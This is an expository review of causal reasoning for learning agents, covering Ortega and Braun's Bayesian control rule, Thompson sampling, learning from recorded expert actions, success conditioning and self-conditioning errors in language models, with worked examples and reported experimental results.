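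The other axioms supply that structure, and they rely on what it means to be indifferent to an extra intervention. Suppose a farmer wants rain and all the background conditions are fixed. We ask her to compare pushing the barometer's needle to "low" with doing that and also making it rain. If she is indifferent, she must think it will rain anyway once the needle is low. If she prefers to add the rain when we ask the same question about pushing the needle to "high", she must think it would otherwise stay dry. Together, these answers show that she believes the needle affects the weather, since she would give the same answer both times if she thought it had no effect.

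This result helps the subjectivist, because it means that causal assumptions can have the same standing as other beliefs. But it doesn't derive the idea of an intervention from probability, because the farmer could not answer the questions unless she already understood the difference between making it rain and finding that it is raining. The theorem also assigns no probabilities to actions. Given the causal model, an action is a function from background conditions to outcomes, much like an act in Savage's theory.

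Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, consider how such beliefs change with experience. Their agent is unsure which causal model M is true. She sets some variables, observes others, and updates by the rule

P(M | do(x), y) is proportional to P(M) P(y | M, do(x))

where x is what she set and y is what she saw. This is the intervening agent's update again, with the causal model as the hidden variable, and the visitor with the barometer used a simple case of it.

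Halpern and colleagues use a story from colonial India to illustrate what can go wrong. A governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, so people begin to breed them. Some of the snakes escape, and soon there are more cobras than before. If the governor had assigned zero probability to every model in which this could happen, Bayes' rule would require him to divide zero by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agent fallback beliefs for observations that she had thought impossible.

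In their other example, an invented tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise without it. Suppose a member gives this belief a probability of 99 per cent. After a ritual, sunrise is certain whether the belief is true or false, so the update rule leaves the probability at 99 per cent for ever. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that looks best produces only results that the agent's beliefs can explain. The members stay wrong because they never skip the ritual, not because they treat their own actions as evidence, so this isn't self-delusion in the sense of the two-box game. Treating actions as interventions prevents that self-delusion, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

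### Causation from an agent's point of view

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed a theory in which causation itself, and not only causal belief, depends on subjects. Roughly, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The theory uses the probability of B supposing that A comes about as a free act, which works much like P(B | do(A)). Pushing down a barometer's needle is not an effective way to make it rain, so the needle doesn't cause the rain. Ortega lists this theory among the philosophical views that fit his mathematics.

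An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. Menzies and Price reply that people know from experience what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and can have this experience before they have any general concept of causation. They compare causation to colour. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) explain in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* that, on this view, our ability to intervene helps to define what a cause is, as our eyesight helps to define what colours are.

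This reply may explain how a child learns the word "cause", but it is less successful as a definition. The theory still needs a criterion for which acts count as free. The choice of an expert who sees where the prize is can't count, since his choice and the prize share a hidden cause. Ruling out such cases seems to require the concept that the theory is trying to define. Dawid avoids the problem by leaving manipulation undefined. In an earlier overview, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) values the agency theory for the practical reason that it separates causes from effects at the outset. That is enough for making decisions but doesn't explain what causation is.

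Another objection is that the theory is too centred on human beings. Continental plates caused earthquakes long before anyone existed to intervene, and nobody can move a plate even now. Woodward, who also defines causes in terms of interventions, considers the theory undesirably subjective. In his view, once we have chosen the variables, the causal relations between them are objective, and agents merely make use of them.

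Price responded in 2007 with a view he calls causal perspectivalism. We know much about the past and little about the future, and we deliberate about what is still open. According to Price, this is why we treat earlier events as causes and later ones as effects. All human beings are in this position, so they agree about causes, which makes causation look independent of them. Evans and colleagues add that our physical abilities matter, because they determine which variables we can manipulate and at what level of detail.

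Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a simple machine to show that the agent need not be human. It fires particles at a small hill. Fast particles go over the hill and never return, while slow ones roll back. The machine records which kind it fired and, separately, whether the particle came back. It loses energy with each fast particle, and every time it fires one, it reduces the chance of firing another by a fixed fraction. Milburn and colleagues say that the machine thereby learns a causal relation, and that this relation is nothing more than the machine's internal settings. Any machine with the same hardware in the same surroundings would learn the same relation.

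The example answers the charge that only humans could have causal concepts, but the rule in this first version is too simple to count as learning about the hill. It depends only on what the machine has fired, so the machine would behave the same way without the hill. Milburn and colleagues also describe machines that compare their predictions with their sensor readings. Such a machine could learn how the particles' speed affects their return, but only if what it fires is to some degree independent of the hill's state. If a hidden mechanism raised the hill whenever the machine was about to fire slowly and lowered it before fast shots, the records would look as if speed affected the particles' return even if it didn't.

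## Choosing actions under uncertainty about the right policy

Suppose an engineer knows how a Mars rover should drive on firm ground and on loose sand, but not which it will land on. The rover must start driving before it can find out, and what it learns will depend partly on how it drives. Ortega and Braun solve this kind of problem with the Bayesian control rule. Because the rule gives the rover probabilities for its own actions, it must also prevent the rover from treating those actions as evidence about the ground.

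### Worlds paired with policies

The designer starts with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis θ consists of the probability P(o | θ, h, a) of each observation o after a history h and an action a, and the policy P(a | θ, h) she would choose if she knew θ was true. Ortega and Braun call such a pair an operation mode. The designer gives each pair a prior probability P(θ) and assumes that the true hypothesis is fixed before the rover acts.

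She might find the policies by maximising expected utility in each world separately, which is often much easier than finding the single best policy for a rover that doesn't know its world. But pairing each policy with a world ties the policy to the environment, as the driver's habits were tied to the roadworks, and this makes the rover vulnerable to self-delusion.

### Deriving the rule

The designer wants the rover to behave as much like the right controller as possible, but doesn't know which controller that is. Ortega and Braun measure the difference between the rover's behavior and the right controller's by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to record what the right controller does using a code designed for the rover's probabilities. It is zero when the rover's probabilities match the controller's.

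Take a single choice. The rover gives firm ground a probability of 3/4 and sand 1/4. On firm ground the right controller always drives fast, and on sand it always drives slowly. If the rover drives fast with probability q, the average relative entropy is

3/4 × log(1/q) + 1/4 × log(1/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 2. This is 1 bit at q = 1/2 and reaches its minimum, about 0.81 bits, at q = 3/4. At q = 1 it is infinite, because the rover would never do what the sand controller always does. The criterion therefore tells the rover to match its probabilities, even though driving fast every time would more often be the right choice.

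For longer histories, let Q(a | h) be the rover's probability of its next action, which the designer must choose. The average relative entropy for that action is

Σ P(θ) P(h | θ) P(a | θ, h) log [P(a | θ, h) / Q(a | h)]

where the sum runs over hypotheses, histories and actions. Three steps give the best Q:

1. The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and only the part −log Q(a | h) depends on the designer's choice. She can ignore the rest.
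2. By Bayes' rule, P(θ) P(h | θ) equals P(h) P(θ | h). For each history, this leaves P(h) times −Σ p(a) log Q(a | h), where p(a) = Σ P(a | θ, h) P(θ | h).
3. A sum of the form −Σ p(a) log Q(a) is smallest when Q equals p.

The solution is therefore

Q(a | h) = Σ P(a | θ, h) P(θ | h)

The same steps apply to the predictions of observations. The result is the conditioning agent from the two-box game, because P(h | θ) contains a factor for every past action. The error comes from averaging over histories. P(h | θ) is the probability of the history if the controller for θ had been driving, but the rover was driving.

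Ortega and Braun correct this by fixing the past actions as interventions and averaging only over the observations. P(h | θ) then becomes

P(o1 | θ, a1) × P(o2 | θ, a1, o1, a2) × ...

There is now a separate criterion for each sequence of past actions, but the three steps work for all of them and give the same rule:

P(a_next | do(past actions), past observations) = Σ P(a_next | θ, h) w(θ)

Here w(θ) is the weight of hypothesis θ. It starts at P(θ), and after the rover does a and observes o it becomes

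w_new(θ) = w(θ) P(o | θ, h, a) / Σ w(θ′) P(o | θ′, h, a)

This is the intervening agent's posterior from the prize-or-frog problem, computed one round at a time using only the likelihood of each observation. The derivation shows which agent comes closest to the right controller under Ortega and Braun's criterion. It doesn't prove that actions should count as interventions, because the criterion already assumes it.

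Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, simulated both mixtures with two possible worlds. In one, the right controller outputs a 1 nine times out of ten, and the world responds with a 1 six times out of ten, whatever the agent does. In the other, the 0s and 1s are swapped. An agent that settled on the true world would differ from the right controller by 0 bits, and one that settled on the wrong world by about 2.65 bits. The mixture that learned from its own actions ended at 0 in some runs and at 2.65 in others, while the mixture with the control rule always approached 0.

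### Sampling a hypothesis

Before each move, the rover can draw one hypothesis at random, with probability w(θ), and follow the policy for that hypothesis instead of averaging its policies. The probability that this leads to action a is Σ w(θ) P(a | θ, h), as in the control rule. The draw doesn't change the rover's beliefs. If it draws "sand", it drives as if on sand for one step but still assigns sand a probability of 1/4.

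*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) identifies this as a general form of a method Thompson proposed in 1933. Thompson wanted to find out which of two drugs was better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested giving each drug to a share of the next patients equal to the probability, on current evidence, that it was the better one. A good drug that had done badly by chance would then stay in the trial.

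Thompson sampling doesn't require a theory of causation, because a doctor choosing between drugs can treat her choices as inputs and assign them no probabilities. She needs the causal calculus only if she starts from a joint model, which assigns probabilities to her choices as well as to the outcomes.

### Three rounds with two levers

Suppose a gambling machine has two levers. One pays out with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, and the player doesn't know which is which. Her two hypotheses are "left is better", with the policy of always pulling left, and "right is better", with the policy of always pulling right. She gives each a weight of 1/2.

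In the first round she happens to draw "left is better", pulls the left lever and wins nothing. This had probability 1/4 if left is better and 3/4 if right is better, so the weight of "left is better" falls to

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4) = 1/4

In the second round she draws "right is better", pulls right and wins. The weight of "left is better" becomes

(1/4 × 1/4) / (1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4) = 1/10

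In the third round she has only a 10 per cent chance of pulling left, but suppose that she does and wins. The weight rises to

(1/10 × 3/4) / (1/10 × 3/4 + 9/10 × 1/4) = 1/4

| Round | Chance of pulling left | Pull and result | Weight of "left is better" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Left, nothing | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Right, win | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Left, win | 1/4 |

Like the imitator with the two boxes, a player who conditioned on her own pulls would have been certain after the first pull that left was better, and she would have kept pulling left forever.

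Usually a player doesn't know the two payout rates, so Ortega and Braun let each lever's rate be any number between 0 and 1, all equally probable at the start. If a lever has won r times and lost f times, its rate m has a Beta distribution, with probability density proportional to m^r (1 − m)^f. The player draws a rate for each lever from its distribution and pulls the lever with the higher draw. After each of the same three rounds, her chance of pulling left next would be 1/3, then 1/6, then 3/10. She changes her mind more slowly because a loss on the left lever is no longer evidence about the right one.

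### When the rule converges

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, show that the agent's action probabilities approach those of the right controller under two conditions, boundedness and consistency. They assume a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

Boundedness is a condition on the evidence for the true hypothesis over a rival, measured by adding up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios round by round. Over any set of rounds in which the agent followed the same policy, this sum must, with high probability, stay within a fixed distance of its average, however long the agent runs. Ortega and Braun show that the weight of the true hypothesis then has a positive lower limit, with probability as close to one as we like. The agent therefore keeps returning to the right policy, and any hypothesis that makes wrong predictions under that policy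 eventually loses its weight.

Some false hypotheses can survive because they make the same predictions as the true one while the agent follows the right policy. Consistency requires their policies to agree with the right one too, at least in the long run. Suppose two hypotheses make the same predictions about the motorway and the back road and differ only about a third road that neither policy uses. If one policy takes the motorway and the other takes the back road, the agent will never observe anything that distinguishes the hypotheses, and it will keep switching between the two roads. Ortega and Braun compare this requirement on policies to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which differences that don't bear on a choice shouldn't affect it.

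Ortega and Braun call these assumptions mild, but boundedness excludes even the machine with two levers. On that machine, each pull of either lever triples the odds for the true hypothesis with probability 3/4 and divides them by three with probability 1/4. After 100 pulls, the net number of triplings averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 9. After 10,000 pulls, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 87. The deviation keeps growing, so no fixed limit can hold. The player still converges on the better lever, because the average grows much faster than the deviation. The conditions are thus sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

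### Tests against other learning methods

Ortega and Braun tested the rule on gambling machines with ten levers, whose payout rates they drew at random. Each method played 1,000 machines for 1,000 rounds. By the end, a strategy that pulled the lever with the best record, apart from occasional random pulls, was choosing the best lever only about 60 per cent of the time. The control rule did much better and finished level with the Gittins strategy, which uses a score for each lever and is optimal when the prior is known and later rewards count for less. The Gittins strategy was clearly better in the early rounds, but its scores took several hours to compute in advance, while the control rule needed no preparation.

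Ortega and Braun also tested the rule on a grid of seven by seven squares, where moves went astray one time in ten. Reaching the goal earned the agent 2.5 points and sent it to a random square. The agent could pass through some walls in one direction only and earned 1 point per crossing, so it could get stuck circling for small rewards. Each hypothesis was a set of estimates of how good each move was from each square, along with an average reward. They compared the rule with R-learning, a standard method for maximising average reward, at several levels of exploration.

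| Method | Average reward at the end, ten runs |
|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.358 |
| R-learning, little exploration | 0.205 |
| R-learning, moderate exploration | 0.306 |
| R-learning, much exploration | 0.231 |

With little or moderate exploration, R-learning improved faster at first, but the control rule overtook it after about 125,000 steps. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) also reports a single run of the rule in a larger maze, lasting a million steps. The rule's rewards began to rise more steeply around step 300,000, presumably because it had escaped one of the inferior loops.

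The same paper reports results for 60 randomly generated problems, each with five possible actions. On the 30 problems with ten states, the rule earned 0.700 on average, compared with 0.606 for R-learning and 0.711 for a planner given the problem in advance. On the 30 with twenty states, the figures were 0.674, 0.568 and 0.691, respectively.

The test problems are small, and Ortega and Braun describe the results as preliminary. The tests support Thompson sampling as a way of exploring, but none of them includes an agent that conditions on its own actions, so they don't show that an agent needs to treat its actions as interventions. The evidence for that comes from the simulation with two worlds and from the later work on imitation.

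### Where random choice is costly

An agent is Bayes-optimal if no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. The control rule is not Bayes-optimal. In the two-lever example, the player thinks before the third round that right is better with probability 9/10, so her chance of winning is 70 per cent on the right and 30 per cent on the left. Under the control rule she pulls left one time in ten, which lowers her overall chance to 66 per cent. Pulling left gives her no extra information, since either lever provides equally strong evidence about which is better.

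Ortega and Braun give a more dramatic example. An agent has two actions, A and B, and observes only its rewards. In one world, it earns a reward by choosing A k times in a row, and choosing B even once sends it back to the start. In the other world, the roles of A and B are reversed.

A Bayes-optimal agent would choose A k times and then know which world it is in, the first if a reward arrives and the second if not. An agent with the control rule starts with a weight of 1/2 on each world. It sees no reward until it completes a run of k identical actions, so until then both weights stay at 1/2 and it picks A or B with equal probability at each step. Completing such a run takes 2^k − 1 steps on average, which is 1,023 for k = 10 and over a million for k = 20.

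The agent does badly because it draws a new hypothesis at every step and abandons each policy before that policy can produce any evidence. Ortega and Braun suggest keeping the same hypothesis for several steps. If the agent kept each one for k steps, it would learn the answer as fast as the Bayes-optimal agent.

But this can fail if the world changes. In their variant, the required run at step t is 10√t steps long. An agent that repeats one action from the start succeeds at step 100, when its run reaches the required 100. An agent that draws a new hypothesis every ten steps would need ten identical draws in a row at step 100, and twenty by step 400. If it doesn't succeed early, it probably never will. Ortega and Braun's agent, which draws a new hypothesis at each step, usually fails to converge. The example doesn't contradict their theorem because boundedness doesn't hold here.

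The control rule also doesn't take into account how bad a mistake would be. In the tribe whose members perform a ritual before every dawn, a member who is 99 per cent sure that the sun needs the ritual would skip it on about one morning in a hundred under this rule. She would eventually discover that the sun rises anyway. But she would skip it just as often if she thought that one missed ritual would mean darkness for ever, because the rule weights each hypothesis only by its probability.

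### Maximising expected utility instead

An agent that maximises expected utility would consider the stakes. AIXI is such an agent, defined in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) as the optimal policy in the mixture of its possible environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is therefore the best agent on average under its prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. The control rule can at most match the average performance of a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior.

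Ortega and Braun object that such an agent requires too much computation. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions and two observations, there are more than a trillion histories of twenty steps. In his thesis, Ortega recalls being astonished by AIXI and then disappointed that practical approximations could barely manage toy problems, while ants with tiny brains find their way across complex terrain. The control rule avoids planning for the mixture, but the designer still needs a good policy for each world, and finding those policies can be intractable too.

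Ortega and Braun also object, in *Adaptive Coding of Actions and Observations*, that an expected-utility agent must settle its policy before it has any data to support its model. This objection is weaker. An optimal policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so an agent that adopts one in advance can still learn from experience. The control rule also relies on a prior.

A bad prior can still do lasting harm to an agent that always chooses what looks best. The tribe is one example, if its members see no reason to risk missing a ritual. Meulemans and colleagues note that even AIXI never comes to act optimally with some priors, and that adding Thompson sampling can help because it makes the agent explore.

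An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need to distinguish conditioning on its own policy from intervening on it. Ortega and Braun point out that choosing a policy amounts to giving it a probability of one. Conditioning on something certain changes nothing, so P(outcome | policy) and P(outcome | do(policy)) are equal. Ortega and Braun use this to explain why most work on adaptive control can ignore causality without error.

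## Learning from the recorded actions of others

The Bayesian control rule needs a designer who can list the possible worlds and find a good policy for each. Nobody can write such a list for driving in traffic or holding a conversation, but there are plenty of records of people doing both. A learner could fit a joint model to the records and act by continuing them. But other people made the records, and their actions carry information that the learner's own actions don't.

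A model fitted to the driver's log can't make this distinction, because every choice in the log came from somebody who had heard the radio. A longer log would make the 82 per cent figure more precise, but the figure would still be wrong for anyone without a radio.

### Training with an expert at hand

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a neural network to treat its own actions as interventions. Training adjusts the network to reduce an error signal, which is a number that measures how badly the network predicted something. Here the error signal is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what it should have predicted. Its average is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training games.

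Each game starts when the trainer draws a value of the hidden variable θ and shows it to the expert but not to the learner. Every round then goes as follows:

1. The learner gives a probability to each action the expert might take now, and draws its own action from those probabilities.
2. The expert reveals what he would have done at this point. The learner receives an error signal for the probability it gave to his action, and the trainer then discards his action.
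3. The learner predicts how the world will respond to the action that it took itself.
4. The world responds, and the learner receives an error signal for that prediction. The learner's action and the response go into its memory.

Ortega and colleagues call the signal about the world's response factual and the signal about the expert's action counterfactual, because the expert never carried out that action. Training penalizes the learner only for giving too little probability to the expert's action, not for the action the learner drew. The training algorithm must also treat the drawn action as a fixed input, so that no correction passes back through the draw.

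The two boxes with the lamp show why this works. The expert chooses the right box 90 per cent of the time, and the lamp is accurate 70 per cent of the time. We can compare 1,000 recordings of the expert with 1,000 games in which an untrained learner picks its first box at random, keeping only the games in each set where the player opened box 2 and saw a red lamp.

| | Recordings of the expert | Games the learner played |
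|---|---|---|
| Prize in box 1 | 35 | 175 |
| Prize in box 2 | 135 | 75 |
| Share with the prize in box 2 | 79% | 30% |
| Chance that the expert would open box 2 next | 74% | 34% |

A network that fits the recordings will learn the conditioning agent's figures, while one that fits its own games will learn the intervening agent's. The second network doesn't need to be given a causal graph, because it chooses at random early in training and those choices are uncorrelated with θ in the data. Later it no longer chooses at random, but its choices still carry no information about θ beyond what is in the history so far.

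Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network gives the right probabilities when its average error is as low as possible, but they don't report training one. Their only experiment, the five-armed bandit simulation, used a known model.

Their procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert also says what he would do in situations that a student has reached. DAgger is meant to give the student practice in situations the expert rarely gets into. A student that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from this practice. But when the expert knows something the student doesn't, the student needs the expert's answers no matter how well it predicts or how much data it has.

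Training on conversations is harder because either party may write any word, so the network has to learn each word in both roles. For three yes-or-no symbols, there are 8 possible histories if the network ignores who produced each symbol and 64 if it takes this into account.

The procedure also fails without a live expert. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1, but the learner opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have followed. The trainer could switch to a recording that begins with box 2, but in that game the prize was probably in box 2 instead. Having recordings of every possible sequence of events wouldn't solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings requires assumptions about what the expert might have known, but leave open how to build these into the training.

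### Asking for a high score

Another way to use recordings is to store each one with its final score. A network such as the Decision Transformer learns to predict each action from the score and the history up to that point. To make it act, the user enters a high score at the start and lets the network continue, as if completing the record of a successful game.

Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the score is itself an action, but the network treats it as an observation. Suppose the passenger asks a model of the driver's log for a morning with a clear road. The road was clear on 66 per cent of mornings, and on 43 per cent it was clear and there were no roadworks. The model's probability of no roadworks therefore rises from 50 per cent to 43/66, or 65 per cent, and it picks the motorway with probability 41/66, or 62 per cent. But her wish for a clear road is not evidence about roadworks,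 and without a radio both roads are equally good for her.

When a model trained on recorded actions is asked for a particular outcome, it can choose an action that produces that outcome only by luck. In a game where half the players take a guaranteed £50 and half take a gamble that pays £100 one time in ten, everyone who wins £100 has gambled. A model trained on records of this game and asked for £100 will therefore gamble every time and win £10 on average.

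*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) introduces ESPER, a method that groups recordings and replaces each score with its group's average. In this game the gamblers would form a group with an average of £10, so asking for the highest score would lead the agent to choose the certain £50. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that the groups can still contain information about luck, and instead conditions on a summary of the future meant to exclude whatever the agent can't control. A later version of *You Can't Count on Luck* corrects an error in its theory and now requires a policy that remembers the whole history.

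*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user wants. Gambling is the best way to get £100, but the user wanted a high average payout. Suppose the trainer instead marks each game as a success with a probability equal to its payout divided by £100. The certain £50 then succeeds half the time and the gamble one time in ten. A model asked for success takes the £50 with probability 5/6, which raises the average payout from £30 to about £43. According to the paper, when success matches what the user wants, asking for it is a cautious improvement whose remaining fault is that it can change behaviour too little.

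The game with diamonds and hearts fits this description. Random players win 3/8 of the time, and a model that imitates the winners wins 2/3 of the time, although it starts with a diamond less often than the random players do. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process, with each new model learning from games played by the previous one, leads to the best policy in the limit.

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
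|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on random games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After retraining once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After retraining twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After retraining three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

From the second row on, a model that starts with a diamond always wins, while one that starts with a heart still wins half the time. Each retraining therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

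### A universal imitator

An agent could also learn from other people's actions when they appear among its observations. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives a theory of such an agent. Ortega published it as a technical report on his own website in March 2026, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

The agent's hypotheses are programs that generate complete histories of actions and observations. Longer programs start with less weight, as in AIXI, but unlike AIXI's programs, these also assign probabilities to the next action. The agent updates the programs' weights using only observations and chooses actions by Thompson sampling.

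Treating actions as interventions does not alone let an agent learn how to behave. If two programs predict the same observations but different actions, observations cannot favour one over the other, and the agent's own actions don't count as evidence. The Bayesian control rule avoided this problem because the designer paired each world with a good policy. Ortega drops the pairing and instead lets the agent observe what others do.

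In his model, the agent and the world write to a single stream of symbols, and a rule called the gate determines which of them writes next. The agent is like a pupil with a worksheet, and the world is like a teacher who writes a number and then either fills in the answer or leaves a blank for the pupil. An answer the teacher fills in is a third-party action. It counts as evidence because the teacher wrote it, even though the pupil might have had to. When the teacher leaves a blank, the answer she would have written is the counterfactual action, and the pupil's behaviour is compared with it.

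The main assumption is that a coin toss decides whether the pupil or the teacher writes each answer. The coin can be biased, and the bias can depend on anything the pupil has seen. But given what she has seen, the toss must be independent of what the teacher's answer would be. The pupil must also decide how she would answer before she finds out who will write.

Suppose the pupil thinks it equally probable that the teacher doubles each number or squares it. In fact the teacher doubles. All the numbers are 3 or more, so a single revealed answer settles the question, and nobody marks the pupil's work. Before the first revealed answer, the pupil gives the right answer a probability of 1/2. The relative entropy between the teacher's probabilities and hers, which we can call the gap, is then −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. After a revealed answer the gap is zero. With a fair coin and two questions, there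 are four equally probable cases:

| First answer | Second answer | Total gap where the teacher writes | Total gap where the pupil writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | Pupil | 1 | 0 |
| Pupil | Teacher | 1 | 1 |
| Pupil | Pupil | 0 | 1 + 1 |
| Average | | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The averages agree because the history fixes the gap before the coin lands, so each gap is equally likely to fall in either column. If the pupil instead writes with probability ρ (rho), a gap of Δ (delta) adds ρΔ to her column on average and (1 − ρ)Δ to the teacher's. Multiplying the teacher's share by ρ/(1 − ρ) makes them equal again. This is Ortega's transfer lemma:

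E[Σ Δ where the agent writes] = E[Σ Δ × ρ/(1 − ρ) where the world writes]

E is the average over everything that might happen. If the pupil has to write three answers out of four, the ratio is three, and the total gap in her column averages three bits for every bit in the teacher's column.

The lemma is useful because there is a limit on the total gap where the world writes. Let w be the starting weight of the program that describes the world correctly. The agent's mixture always gives what the world writes at least w times the probability that this program gives it, so the logarithm of the ratio between them can never exceed −log w. Third-party actions are part of what the world writes, and on average their gaps can't add up to more than this. If ρ/(1 − ρ) is never above some number r, then

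expected total gap where the agent writes ≤ r × (−log w)

On the worksheet, w is 1/2 and r is 1, so the limit is 1 bit. An endless worksheet reaches this limit exactly, because the pupil fills in an expected 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 blank before the teacher first reveals an answer. For a world whose program has a weight of 2^(−1000), the limit is 1,000 bits with a fair coin. If every question has one right answer, the expected number of wrong answers is at most this limit converted to natural logarithms, about 693. The theorem doesn't determine when the agent will make them.

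Ortega shows that, with a suitable gate and world, the agent can learn any rule for answering prompts that a computer could follow, including a rule for maximising reward. But the agent only approaches what the world would have written, including any mistakes, and Ortega does not claim that it earns the most reward or that it is safe. The comparison between agent and world also uses only what the history reveals. If the teacher knows which box has the prize but the history doesn't reveal it, the pupil's target is to choose each box with equal probability. Like AIXI, the agent is an ideal that no computer could run in full.

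The pupil can learn the rule this way only if she doesn't know when she will have to write. Suppose the teacher puts a red dot beside each number whose answer she will leave blank. The pupil compares two hypotheses: the teacher always doubles, or she doubles where there is no dot and squares where there is one. Both correctly predict every answer the teacher reveals, and the pupil's own answers aren't evidence, so the two weights never change. If they start out equal, she keeps getting half of the dotted questions wrong. A prior that favours short programs would give "always doubles" more weight at the start, but practice would not increase that weight.

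The result also fails if the teacher chooses which answers to blank out based on what they are. If she blanks out every "no", the pupil sees only "yes" and learns to write "yes" in every blank.

The pupil does have to know afterwards which answers were hers, so she can leave them out of the evidence. A chat system that marks the start of the model's turn could meet both requirements only if the same mark also came before answers written by people.

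### Language models and their own output

Developers first train a language model to predict text written by people who knew things they didn't write down. When the model writes, it predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a certain research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who named an author in its training data usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect such errors to be small when the rest of the text makes the unstated facts clear.

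To demonstrate self-delusion in the strict sense, an experiment needs a fact that was available to whoever produced the training data but not to the model, and it has to show that the model's own guess makes it more confident about that fact. The simulated padlock comes close, since the model predicted that its own guesses at the hidden switches would open the lock, but that was a small model built for the purpose. Tests on large language models have found related behaviour, but it could have other explanations.

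Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to whole numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the basic test, the largest version of the open model Qwen3 tested there, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

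Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were in the history, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Much larger models were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the effect isn't just one mistake carried forward.

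It isn't clearly self-delusion either, because the dictionary was in front of the model and no fact about the world was hidden. But the model didn't know who was writing. In human text, a page full of wrong sums suggests a careless author who will get the next sum wrong too. A model that draws this conclusion about itself has taken its own past behaviour as evidence about its future behaviour, as in the game with diamonds and hearts. The model could also have treated the wrong answers as examples of how to do the task. Sinha and colleagues note that learning from examples and self-conditioning may both come from predicting the most likely continuation. Attributing the same wrong answers to another speaker would test whether it matters whose answers they are.

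They also looked at failed runs of language-model agents on more realistic tasks. They estimated that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a set of problems for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 per cent in a simulated online shop and 48 per cent on simulated household tasks. These figures are rough. They are based on reading notes about each failure and looking for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, which an agent might do simply because it has no better plan.

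In a newer test, reported in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model process a list of records, numbering each one. Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in its history, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When he also stated the correct count before each later message, it returned to the right number within two steps in every run. The simpler explanation for why the model continued from the wrong number is that, as Serval points out, the task told it to continue from its previous number. He notes that a person given the same instruction might do the same.

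The same model also had to recognise records it had seen before, and it became less accurate late in the list. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the history, the error rate still rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The error counts are small, but they suggest that a long history can cause errors even when it contains no mistakes to learn from.

A model can also act badly while its beliefs are correct. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid. On each move the model saw the current grid but none of its earlier moves, so those moves couldn't mislead it. In three failures they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. But what the model had just written could still influence it. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the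 start of its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow the replacement.

### Reinforcement learning on a model's own actions

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. These models were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for producing a likely continuation. Another is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh.

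The experiments don't show which reason is right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, which suggests that the training matters. But deleting old turns reduced the effect in ordinary models without further training. Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped some models at first, but the checking soon used up the space they had for text, and other models made new mistakes while checking.

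In theory, reinforcement learning should help with self-delusion itself. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes it, which fits the improvement they saw with the padlock. They suggest that this may be part of why reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models more capable.

Whether a new model benefits from training on an older model's text depends on the feedback. Ortega and colleagues warn that if the text simply joins the next collection of training data, the new model will only confirm the old one's errors. If developers mark invented authors as mistakes, a model can learn not to rely on its own guesses. Otherwise, those names just appear more often in the next model's training data.

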